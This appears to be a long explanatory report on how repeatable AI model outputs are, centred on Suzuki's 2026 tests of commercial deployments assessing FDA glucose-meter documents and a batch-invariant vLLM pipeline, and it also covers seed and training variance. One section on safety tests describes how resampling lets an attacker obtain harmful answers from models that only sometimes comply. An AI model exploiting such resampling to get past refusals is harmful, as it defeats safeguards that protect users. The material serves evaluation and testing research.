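Suzuki built 70 prompts from public US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents about blood glucose meters. Each prompt contained between 12,000 and about 500,000 characters and one requirement from FDA guidance. In October 2026, Suzuki sent every prompt to fourteen deployments, five times on each of two consecutive days. A deployment is a model reached by a particular route, such as Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon Bedrock. The deployments covered seven models from three companies, with each model reached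 by two routes. Suzuki set temperature and seed to 0 wherever the service accepted those settings.

### Settings that services reject or ignore

No deployment applied both temperature 0 and a fixed seed. Eight rejected temperature 0, so Suzuki ran them at their default sampling. These were the two routes each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The four deployments of Google's Gemini models accepted temperature 0 but ignored it. Only the older Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0. Only the OpenAI and Google deployments accepted a seed.

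The providers have deliberately withdrawn these controls. Anthropic tells developers that any non-default temperature returns an error from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Google has ignored the temperature setting since Gemini 3.6 Flash and plans to return an error in future models. For developers who want more determinism, Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules. Such rules can narrow what a model is likely to write, but they cannot guarantee identical output. OpenAI's customers encountered the change earlier. A forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message rejecting any temperature other than the default of 1.

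OpenAI described its seed setting as only a best effort to make outputs repeatable. Outputs would "mostly" be identical if the seed, the request and a code for the server's configuration all matched. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also warns that determinism is not guaranteed. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that OpenAI has deprecated the setting in its Chat Completions interface and asks what to use instead.

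In Suzuki's test, all four OpenAI deployments accepted seed 0, but two replies to the same prompt on the same day differed at least 97% of the time. A customer cannot tell whether the service ignored the seed or small changes in the logits undid its effect. A company that writes "temperature 0, seed 0" into its test records may therefore be recording settings that had no effect.

### Labels, evidence and wording

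The table shows how many of the 70 prompts got five replies on the first day that were not all the same. The first figure in each pair is for the model maker's own service and the second is for a cloud platform (Azure, Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform).

| Model | Temperature 0 | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ignored | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |
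| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Applied | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rejected | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Rejected | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 |

Every deployment changed its text on at least two prompts. Twelve also changed a label, ten of them within a day and the two Gemini 3.8 Flash deployments between the days. The OpenAI counts are slightly inflated because Suzuki treated 39 replies that reached the length limit without a usable answer as different in every respect.

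The quoted evidence changed more often than the label in twelve of the fourteen deployments. These counts probably understate how often the evidence changed, because Suzuki treated two quotations as the same passage if they overlapped by even one character. Claude Haiku 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's service, gave the same label all five times on 57 prompts but cited different passages on 30 of them. An expert checking the draft would have reached the same label from different pages depending on the run, and might have found some pages less convincing than others.

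Claude Opus 5.5 gave all three labels in five replies to the same prompt. The requirement was that "this study" include at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. One reply answered Satisfied and cited precision studies that used ten meters. Another answered Not satisfied and cited interference studies, in which the manufacturer tested five meters with two replicates each. These two replies quoted the same document but applied the requirement to different studies in it. The other three answered Cannot determine. Suzuki does not say which label is correct, because the experiment measured only whether the replies agreed.

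Variation also depended on the route. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best test because it ran at temperature 0 and without hidden reasoning (text that some models write for themselves before answering). With the same version and settings on both routes, its text changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service and on only 2 through Bedrock. A company that validates a model on one route and then uses the other has therefore not tested the deployment it uses.

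A customer also could not rely on one day's results. On each of the two days, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five replies to every prompt. But the label changed between the days for one prompt on one route and two prompts on the other, although the model's name stayed the same. Names can also be misleading. By 13 October, one of Google's routes was sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, while the other still served the older model. Google had announced this in its release notes.

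Label changes became more common in seven of eight deployments when Suzuki repeated the test with reasoning at its minimum. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's service, they rose from 14 prompts to 42, though some of that rise came from replies that reached the length limit. Suzuki ran this test because hidden reasoning gives a model many more tokens in which to diverge, so it seemed a likely cause of the changes. The increase may have occurred because reasoning often leads a model to the same conclusion by different paths, while a model that answers at once depends more on its first few tokens. The test covered only the eight deployments that allow minimal reasoning. OpenAI does not let customers turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra, and according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers cannot turn it off for that model either.

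### What five identical replies rule out

A zero in the table means only that Suzuki saw no change in five replies. If a deployment departs from its usual label with probability p each time, the 95% upper bound on p after n identical replies is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For five replies the bound is 0.45, so they rule out only a change probability above 45%. A deployment that changes its label one time in ten would still show no change in five replies 59% of the time. The 45% bound also assumes that the five replies gave the usual label and not a rarer one. If two labels were equally likely, all five replies would agree one time in 16, or about 6%, which is above the 5% threshold.

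The 70 prompts together are more informative. If no prompt's label changes, the upper limit on the share of prompts that would show a change in five replies is 4.2%. This treats the prompts as independent, although they came from only 49 combinations of device and requirement. To lower the upper limit for a single prompt to 1%, a tester would need about 300 replies to it. At the list prices Suzuki used, 300 replies to each of the 70 prompts would cost about $6,000 for GPT-6 Astra alone, several times the $1,291 cost of the calls in the main experiment.

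In a follow-up test, Suzuki sent the deployments 49 much shorter prompts, each with six selected passages instead of whole documents. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 through Bedrock returned identical text all five times for every prompt. On the second day, two of its replies to the same prompt differed 24% of the time, and at least one label changed. Identical replies on one day therefore did not guarantee identical replies on the next. The two Gemini models, through Google's own developer service, returned identical text for all 49 prompts on both days. Nine deployments still varied on nearly every prompt, so very long inputs were not the main cause of the variation.

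### The same measurement in 2024

Researchers made this kind of measurement while the main services still accepted temperature 0. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. They counted how many questions got the same answer in all ten runs, and how many got identical text each time.

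With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer every time on 99.6% of a set of navigation puzzles, but its text was identical every time on 46%. On college mathematics, it chose the same answer every time on 50% of questions and never produced identical text every time. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, was the least stable, giving the same answer all ten times on 7% of the mathematics questions. Accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 15% between runs. When Atil and colleagues ran the small Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs, without the optimisations that services use for speed, its output was identical every time. They could only guess what the services did differently.

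Suzuki's ten replies per prompt, collected over two days, allow a rough comparison with 2024. All ten replies gave the same label on 61% to 100% of prompts, depending on the deployment, compared with 7% to 99.6% in 2024, when the prompt included worked examples. The text was no more stable than before. Nine of the fourteen deployments in 2026 did not return identical text all ten times for any prompt.

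These figures do not show that services have become more repeatable, because the tasks were quite different and Suzuki's prompts offered three labels, while some of the 2024 questions had ten options. Most of the 2026 deployments also sampled at their default temperature, which should have made them less stable. In both years, the answer was more stable than the text around it, so a test that compares only final answers will miss most of the variation.

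### A pipeline that repeated byte for byte

In a second experiment, Suzuki tried to build a repeatable alternative. Suzuki has a commercial interest in the resulting pipeline. GFLOPS, the Tokyo company Suzuki works for, sells it as AskDona Assessment, and Suzuki is the inventor on a provisional patent application for it. Anyone with an account can check the findings about commercial services by sending similar prompts, but nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results for the pipeline.

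The pipeline runs Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU with vLLM's batch-invariant mode switched on. Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts five times on each of two days, and of the 700 replies, all ten to each prompt were identical. A private server that handles one request at a time might have given identical replies without this mode, so Suzuki also sent the prompts from eight senders at once. With batch invariance on, all 350 replies matched the earlier ones. With it off and nothing else changed, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. Batch invariance made the run 18% longer.

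Since Gemma ran at temperature 0 throughout, sampling cannot explain those five changed labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed nearly as many, four, through Anthropic's service, also at temperature 0. Suzuki could observe the commercial services only from outside, though, and does not say what caused their variation.

A model is only one part of such a system. The pipeline first extracts text from each PDF, using another model to read scanned pages. It cuts the text into chunks of at most 1,400 characters, converts each chunk into an embedding (a list of numbers used for searching), and retrieves the six chunks that best match the requirement. Gemma then writes the assessment, and a fixed rule checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites. At every stage the software records a hash, a short value computed from the data that changes if even one byte changes.

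Suzuki ran this on 337 FDA documents and 776 device-requirement pairs. Reruns on other days, in different orders, with different numbers of simultaneous tasks and on another machine with the same type of GPU all produced the same hashes, as did runs that were interrupted and resumed. Four runs on a second set of documents, about infusion pumps, also agreed with one another.

Other stages also needed protection. When Suzuki switched off batch invariance only for the model that reads scanned pages, the extracted text changed in 13 of 42 documents. Elasticsearch, a standard search engine, returned different passages for 3 of 33 queries after Suzuki rebuilt its approximate index from the same data in the same order. Even a perfectly repeatable language model could then give a different answer, because it had received different passages.

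### A different GPU

Suzuki then moved the pipeline to an Nvidia H100 and kept the software and settings the same. The text of ten scanned documents changed, every set of embeddings changed at least slightly, and 126 of the 776 prompts changed because the search chose different passages or the text had changed. The other 650 prompts were identical, but Gemma's replies to them could still differ, and 30 of their labels changed.

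In total, 34 of the 776 labels changed, and the 126 altered prompts accounted for only four of those changes. Most of the disagreement came from how the two chips carry out the arithmetic in the last stages, not from the passages the model read. Most changes were between Satisfied and Cannot determine, and only one label went from Not satisfied to Satisfied.

A second H100 later reproduced the first H100's results exactly. Both types of chip were therefore repeatable, although they gave different answers. Fixing the configuration determines which answer a user will see each time, but gives no reason to prefer that answer.

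An ordinary vLLM setting, the limit on how many prompt tokens it processes in one step, had a similar effect. When Suzuki lowered the limit from 16,600 to 4,096 tokens and ran eight assessments at once, the raw replies differed from the reference run on 122 items in one run and 114 in another, and the two runs differed from each other on 143. When the assessments ran one at a time with the same limit, the replies on all 776 items matched the reference. Suzuki kept vLLM's batch-invariant mode on throughout, and Qin and colleagues had already reported the same weakness in that mode.

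### Audit and change control

Repeatability within a fixed configuration lets an auditor regenerate a record. Suppose an inspector asks in 2028 why an expert accepted a meter in 2026. The company can run the stored documents through the archived configuration and compare the hashes. A match shows the system still produces the draft the expert saw, and the inspector can read the exact passages and prompt that produced it. This works as long as the company has a suitable GPU. European rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, but a type of GPU may not be available for that long.

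It also lets a company list the effects of a change, for the same reason it helps with regression tests. After the move to the H100, the company would have had a list of 34 labels to reconsider, along with any expert judgments that relied on them.

Engineers can also use the hashes to locate the cause, by finding the first stage at which they differ. On the H100, the text of ordinary digital pages still matched, but the scanned pages and embeddings did not. When Suzuki lowered the token limit, the prompts still matched but Gemma's replies differed, so the problem had to be in the last stage. If a company replaces one document, it needs to rerun the model only for assessments whose retrieved passages have changed.

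It is debatable whether an audit needs byte-identical outputs. In *From Accuracy to Auditability*, a survey of financial AI, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish identical outputs from outputs consistent enough to support the same decision. They hold that a decision is auditable only if somebody can reconstruct and independently verify it, which requires at least the weaker kind of consistency. Exact equality is easier to check, because a program can compare two hashes, while somebody has to judge whether two differently worded reasons mean the same thing.

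Zhou and colleagues also give an example in which the decision stays fixed but the reasons given for it vary. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants why, and some use KernelSHAP, a program that uses random samples to estimate which facts about an applicant mattered most to the model. Zhou and colleagues kept a credit model's weights fixed and ran KernelSHAP 30 times per applicant with different seeds. With 100 samples, a common setting, the overlap between the sets of top three reasons averaged 0.76 on a German credit dataset, where 1 means identical sets. Fixing the seed would make the lender give the same three reasons every time, but another seed might have given the applicant different ones. TreeSHAP, an exact method for models built from decision trees, does not depend on a seed and scored 1.

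Companies can get part of the benefit of repeatability by storing every output. This preserves what the expert saw, even after the hardware is gone. Suzuki objects that a stored output cannot show whether the system would still produce it or which later changes would alter it. This objection gives a company that updates its system often a good reason to want repeatability, but it is a weaker reason for an auditor who only needs to know what the expert read.

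### What Suzuki did not establish

Suzuki states that repeatability does not make an assessment correct and is not enough for validation. The study did not measure how often the labels were right or whether an expert would have chosen the same evidence. It also found no regulation that requires byte-level repeatability, though some drafts come close (see the later section on legal rules). The evidence for repeatability is a set of successful reruns on one type of GPU with one main model, not a proof like the one Qin and colleagues produced for their server.

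The reference run contained errors that repetition would never have exposed. The quotation check rejected 41 quotations because they did not appear in the passages Gemma had cited, and changed 32 labels to "Cannot determine" because no valid quotation was left. Comparing quotations with their source is a small piece of verification against a written rule, but no such rule could establish whether a genuine quotation came from the right study.

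Exact repetition can also hide a model's uncertainty. Disagreement between replies is a useful warning that a model is unsure, and the five replies from Claude Opus 5.5 about the number of meters gave a reviewer good reason to look more closely. The RTX PRO 6000 pipeline would answer such a question the same way every time, without that warning. Suzuki's remedy is to vary the configuration deliberately, as in the H100 run. An expert could sensibly start by checking the 30 labels that changed on identical prompts.

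## Changing the wording or the training seed while all else is fixed

Suzuki changed the chip and kept the prompts the same. A tester can instead keep the configuration fixed and change the wording of a question or the seed, to find out how well one repeatable answer represents the others the model could have given.

### One random number and three wordings

Suppose the shop's chatbot samples its replies, and its first token is always "No" or "Yes". The two tokens divide the interval from 0 to 1, with "No" first, and the first random number from the fixed seed is u = 0.62.

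| Customer's wording | Probability of "No" | Answer at u = 0.62 | Expected "No" answers from 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I return a kettle after 40 days? | 0.64 | No | 640 |
| Is a kettle bought 40 days ago still returnable? | 0.60 | Yes | 600 |
| My kettle is 40 days old, so I can still return it, right? | 0.20 | Yes | 200 |

The first two wordings have nearly the same probabilities, but u falls just inside the stretch for "No" for one and just outside it for the other. A tester who used only this seed would see the chatbot reverse its answer about the shop's policy. Yet only 4% of seeds, those whose first number lies between 0.60 and 0.64, give different answers to these two wordings.

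The third wording is a leading question and changes how the chatbot behaves, but at u = 0.62 it gets the same answer as the second. Testing with this seed alone therefore cannot distinguish a harmless rewording from a serious one. Testing with many seeds would easily distinguish them.

Greedy decoding would produce "No" for the first two wordings and "Yes" for the third, which hides the 36% to 40% of sampled replies to the first two that would have been "Yes". With two options, the greedy answer also changes abruptly at a probability of 0.5, so a rewording that lowers the probability of "No" from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the answer on every run.

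### A failure on one draw in a hundred

Suppose one model gives an unacceptable reply on 1% of draws, whatever the prompt, and another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A tester sends both the same 1,000 prompts, with a separate recorded seed for each prompt.

| Test | Model that fails on 1% of draws | Model that fails on 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One seed per prompt | About 10 prompts fail | About 10 prompts fail |
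| The same seeds again | The same prompts fail | The same prompts fail |
| One new seed per prompt | About 10 prompts fail, nearly all of them different | The same prompts fail |
| 300 seeds per prompt | About 951 prompts fail at least once | The same prompts fail |

Testing one seed per prompt gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate for both models, but it is not enough to distinguish them, even if the test is rerun with the same seeds. Correcting the ten observed failures would fix most of the problem in one model and almost none in the other. The difference matters when users can ask for a new reply. If a model fails on 1% of draws for every prompt, someone who asks any forbidden question 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

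The test is weaker still if the tester uses the same seed for every prompt. Suppose that for every prompt, the bad reply begins with a token that occupies the last hundredth of the line. At u = 0.62, all 1,000 prompts pass, and the zero-failure bound would put the failure rate below 0.30% when it is really 1%. The bound assumes independent draws, but all 1,000 prompts share one draw. One seed in a hundred would make every prompt fail. Real models are less extreme, because bad replies begin in different ways and later random numbers matter too, but giving each prompt its own seed is still safer.

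### What a single answer misses in safety tests

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared greedy answers with large numbers of sampled ones. They also extended the zero-failure bound to cases where some replies fail. If S of n sampled replies fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is the value at which S or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. When S = 0, this is the earlier formula. Ten failures in 1,024 replies give a bound of about 1.7%.

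One of their tests used a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It appeared to have forgotten them when judged by its greedy answers, but some of its sampled answers were still correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%, though the true chance may have been lower.

Scholten and colleagues also sent harmful requests to three small models and scored the toxicity of the replies. For the requests they examined closely, 1,024 sampled replies scored higher on average than the greedy reply. But when they tested two other ways of making a model forget, the greedy score matched the average of the samples, and individual replies varied widely around that average.

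Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument about safety tests. They compare one greedy reply to each harmful request with eight sampled replies, and count a failure if any of the eight is harmful. The failure rate rises from 3% to 28% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, from 6% to 32% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 60% to 75% for Phi-2. But the caption to these numbers refers to "our simulations", so they illustrate the argument and are not good evidence about the three models.

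The comparison also counts eight sampled replies per request but only one greedy reply. If every request had a 4% chance of a harmful reply on each draw, 28% of requests would produce at least one in eight draws. A rise from 3% to 28% could therefore come almost entirely from the number of attempts.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides better evidence from four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label over the 20 runs. The average was 24.9%, but it fell to 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, while the 15 requests about self-harm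 hardly ever changed label.

Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the labels differed across the five seeds for 5.1% of requests at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature 1. But the models complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of replies. Larsen suspects that some of those replies were too incoherent to be harmful. Greedy runs did not understate the average rate of compliance here, although the work of Joshi and colleagues suggests that they would.

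A single run missed many requests that succeeded only sometimes. In 454 pairings of a model with a request, or 13% of the total, the model fully complied at least once in 20 runs. For half of these pairings, an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average.

Larsen also found that a single greedy run of Llama 3.1 8B gave the majority label 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single run at temperature 1. Larsen compared each run only with others at the same temperature, so the 98.7% measures how consistent greedy runs were with one another, not how well a greedy run predicts what users will see from a product that samples.

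The labelling was not perfectly repeatable either. At temperature zero, the label for Qwen 2.5 7B changed between seeds on 81 requests. For at least nine of these, all five replies were identical, so the difference came from the judge. A safety test with an unrepeatable judge can therefore give different results even when the model is perfectly repeatable.

### Rewording a benchmark

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of wording with four tasks from GLUE, an older language benchmark. In one, the model decides whether a film review is positive, and in another whether two questions ask the same thing. They produced three new versions of each item that kept the correct answer. One was a paraphrase, one had small changes such as synonyms, and one was deliberately confusing. They then calculated a robustness ratio:

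R = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / (3 × A₀)

where A₀ is the accuracy on the original items and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies on the three new versions. A ratio of 1 means that rewording costs nothing.

With one greedy answer per item, GPT-4o's ratio was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the task. At these ratios, a model that got 90% of the original items right would get about 68% to 76% of the reworded ones right. When Joshi and colleagues instead sampled ten answers and took the most common, GPT-4o's ratio rose to between 0.87 and 0.93. Most of the 17 models showed a similar pattern, though greedy decoding did slightly better in a few cases, such as Vicuna-7B on film reviews.

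Single greedy answers made the models look worse than they could be in this test, but made them look safer in the safety simulation. The test compares one answer with a vote of ten, so it does not show that randomness itself made the models more robust. A fairer test would also include a single sampled answer.

I would not rely on the exact numbers. The paper marks one of its other accuracy charts as a placeholder, and the caption for LLaMA-3 8B gives a range of 0.89 to 0.96 but lists two of the four tasks at 0.80 and 0.86.

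Another test asked models to summarise news articles to specific instructions, for example in two neutral sentences about the financial impact. LLaMA-3's greedy summaries met every requirement 48% of the time. When Joshi and colleagues drew eight summaries and kept the best, this rose to 64%. But they chose the best using the same scores they used for grading, and one of those scores relied on a human-written summary. A company could not choose this way in ordinary use, because it would not have that summary.

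### The dispute over deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues claim in their paper's title that deterministic inference "kills". They argue that a single greedy reply can hide correct answers, other lines of reasoning and rare harmful replies. They add that determinism lets an attacker who has found a harmful prompt rely on it every time.

Greedy decoding can miss the answer that a model would give most often under sampling. Suppose the right answer can begin with any of three tokens, each with probability 0.2, and the wrong answer begins with a single token that has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding produces the wrong answer every time, although 60% of sampled answers are right. Joshi and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of nine samples would be right 73% of the time.

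These objections apply to greedy decoding and to testing with a single run, but repeatable inference requires neither. Batch-invariant kernels work at any temperature, although Joshi and colleagues take the kernels' designers to be recommending greedy decoding. Qin and colleagues' definition of a deterministic server also covers sampling.

A tester can run many wordings and seeds and record each one, so that every run is repeatable and the full set shows how much the results vary. Batch invariance keeps server load from adding to that variation. Joshi and colleagues also recommend fixing the seeds and the number of samples in evaluations, so the two sides disagree less about testing than the title suggests.

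Wordings are harder to cover than seeds. A tester can draw seeds at random, so the zero-failure bound applies to a prompt that passes with all of them. But nobody has a list of all the ways customers will phrase a question. If another model writes 300 paraphrases, the bound applies only to the kind of paraphrases that model writes. Testing both wordings and seeds also takes many more replies. With ten wordings per question and 300 seeds per wording, 1,000 questions require 3 million replies.

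If a finished product uses greedy decoding and its server is repeatable, users cannot get a rare harmful reply by sending the same prompt again. But a prompt whose greedy reply is harmful will produce that reply for every user who sends it, and attackers can still change the wording.

Scholten and colleagues give some support to those who want less randomness. They found that sampling exposed information a model was supposed to have forgotten, so they trained the model to vary less on those topics and set the temperature to zero whenever the model's confidence was high enough. Both measures reduced the leaks. Testing a model with many random samples is consistent with then releasing it with less randomness.

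### How a training seed can decide an untested case

Training uses random numbers too. They usually set the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and they may also determine small changes to those examples. Two runs on the same data with different training seeds therefore normally end with different weights.

A very small model shows why this can matter even when both versions pass every test. Suppose a hospital wants to predict serious illness from two facts about an X-ray. Let x₁ be 1 if the image shows a shadow and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if it came from a portable scanner and 0 if not. The model predicts illness when

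w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0.5.

In the hospital's archive, every patient with a shadow was seriously ill and nobody else was. Staff also used the portable scanner for exactly those patients, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the archive perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, ordinary training adjusts both weights by the same amount at each step. It brings their sum to 1 but doesn't change the difference between them, which the seed determined.

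| Training seed | Starting weights | Final weights | Errors on the archive | Score for a shadow on an ordinary scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 and −0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | None | 0.9, ill |
| Second | −0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | None | 0.2, not ill |

Each model is perfectly repeatable, and retraining it with the same seed gives the same weights. But one has learned mainly about shadows and the other mainly about scanners. Tests on patients from the archive could not distinguish the two models, yet the second would miss sick patients as soon as the hospital changed how it used its scanners.

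D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They give examples from image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genetics, in which models with similar test scores behaved differently once conditions changed. The models are now old, but the reasoning does not depend on their age. If the training data do not determine how a model should treat a new kind of case, the seed can determine how it does.

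An overall score can also hide differences within the test data. *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, a Google study by Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, examined the randomness that hardware and software tools add to training. Overall accuracy barely changed between runs, but accuracy on some parts of the data varied far more. If a group makes up 2% of the test data, a drop in its accuracy from 90% to 80% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

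### Ten training seeds and their certificates

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) examines certified robustness, a property that accuracy does not measure. A network is certified robust on an image if a program can prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel alters the network's answer. (The section on a collision-avoidance network explains how such proofs work.) Le and Cao trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and ten more to detect frost in images of Mars, changing only the training seed within each group. They then tried to certify each network on 100 test images, allowing five minutes per image.

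| Dataset | Pixel change ε | Images certified, average | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points for the MNIST networks and 0.198 for the Mars networks, partly because Le and Cao stopped each run when it reached a target accuracy. Someone choosing between the MNIST networks by accuracy would therefore have seen almost no difference, even though the share of images certified differed by 83 percentage points between the best and worst networks.

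The MNIST spread looks so large partly because Le and Cao measured it at ε = 0.007. The average share of certified images falls by about 59 points between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, so a network that tolerates slightly larger changes than another can have far more certified images. At that slope, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the change a network can tolerate, or roughly 14% of 0.007. This is still much greater than the variation in accuracy. An uncertified image is also not necessarily vulnerable, since the program may have run out of time.

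Le and Cao object to dismissing the variation on the grounds that a company can train ten networks and use the one with the most certificates. They say this treats the seed as a setting to tune, and that the chosen network may do no better on new images. To test the second point, they split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 for MNIST, but between 0.311 and 0.834 for Mars frost.

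For MNIST, choosing the best seed would have worked. The Mars result is less clear than Le and Cao suggest, because with only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.311 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. A company that chooses a seed this way should therefore check it on images that it did not use to choose the seed.

Each certificate is a proof about one network and the region around one image, so it holds however the company selected that network, even by choosing a lucky seed. It does not extend to another network trained by the same method with a different seed.

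### What a fixed training seed supports

A fixed training seed helps a team rebuild the same model. An auditor could then confirm that a released model came from the stated data and code by retraining it and comparing the weights bit for bit. The arithmetic must also be repeatable. Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic training increased GPU time by up to 746% on one type of GPU, to about eight and a half times the usual amount, and by up to 196% on another.

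Rebuilding a model does not show how well the training method usually works. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that proposed ways to improve certified robustness. Each paper's largest gain was between 2.04 and 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The gains may still be real, because those papers used other networks and training methods, whose results may vary less between seeds, but a result from one seed is weak evidence of an improvement.

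Suppose a new training method is exactly as good as an old one, and the results of each vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, the largest value for the Mars networks. If researchers train one network with each method and the results follow a normal distribution, the new method will appear at least 8 points better about 32% of the time. Fixing both seeds would make this false improvement repeatable. If they train ten networks with each method and compare the averages, the chance of a false improvement that large falls to about 6%.

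## An image classifier: why a continuous function can still surprise

Le and Cao's certificates are proofs that small changes to the pixels will not alter a network's answer. An engineer might ask why that needs a proof. An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, normally draws no random numbers when it runs, so it is usually repeatable under a fixed configuration. It is also a continuous function of the pixels, because it only adds, multiplies and applies simple functions without jumps. The engineer might therefore expect similar images to get similar results, so that a tester could check a good spread of images and infer the rest by interpolating between the results.

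This argument is better than the fixed-seed argument because it at least concerns inputs that nobody has run. Engineers have long relied on similar reasoning for other machines.

### Volume knobs and software

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why this reasoning works for some systems but fails for software. The essays accompanied his resignation from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military software, resigned because he believed nobody would be able to trust the system's software.

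Continuous functions describe the behaviour of an analogue system, such as an amplifier. Small changes in the inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in the outputs, so the system "can contain no hidden surprises", provided that its components stay within their normal operating range. Wordyard (2007), a blog, gives the example of a radio's volume knob. Someone who knows how loud the radio is at two positions can infer how loud it will be in between.

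Digital systems have separate states with nothing in between. Engineers can test every state if there are only a few, such as the 256 settings of the controller with eight switches. Computer chips have far more states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has a huge number of states and little repetition. The functions that describe it are not continuous, so a calendar program may handle 28 February and 1 March correctly and still crash on 29 February.

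Neural networks are software, but they compute a continuous function, so they do not fit neatly into this scheme. Many of them resemble what Parnas calls a hybrid system, an analogue circuit with a few parts, such as diodes, that have separate operating states. The ReLU, a common component of networks, passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, much as a diode lets current through in only one direction. As long as no ReLU in such a network switches on or off, the scores are a linear function of the input.

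Engineers can verify a hybrid system by analysing each state separately, but Parnas notes that such systems usually have few states. A network with 1,000 ReLUs has up to 2^1000 on-off patterns, or about 10^301. Nobody could check these one by one, although many can never occur and the programs in the next section can handle large groups at once.

### What continuity guarantees

A function f is continuous at a point x if, for every tolerance t > 0, there is a distance d > 0 such that

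|f(x′) − f(x)| < t for every x′ with |x′ − x| < d.

Continuity means that for any limit on how much the output may change, however small, there is some distance d such that moving the input by less than d keeps the change below that limit. There is no minimum for d, which may be a metre or a billionth of a millimetre and may differ from one point to the next.

Suppose a function is 0 everywhere between 0 and 1 except in a narrow spike, where it rises from 0 at 0.549999 to 1 at 0.55, then falls back to 0 at 0.550001. The function is continuous. A tester who tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets eleven zeros, and interpolating between them gives zero everywhere, although the true value at 0.55 is 1. To keep the output within 0.1 of its value at the top of the spike, the input must stay within one ten-millionth of 0.55.

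The map 4x(1 − x) from the first section is another example. Applying it 22 times gives a polynomial of degree 4,194,304, and every polynomial is continuous. Yet starting values of 0.4 and 0.4000001 gave results 0.4150 apart.

An engineer who knows only that a function is continuous therefore cannot conclude that it has "no hidden surprises". Amplifier designers usually also know roughly how strongly each component responds to its input, which limits how much the output can change between two tests. A trained network doesn't come with this information, so someone has to work it out.

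### How far one test reaches

That figure is the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, define it as the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

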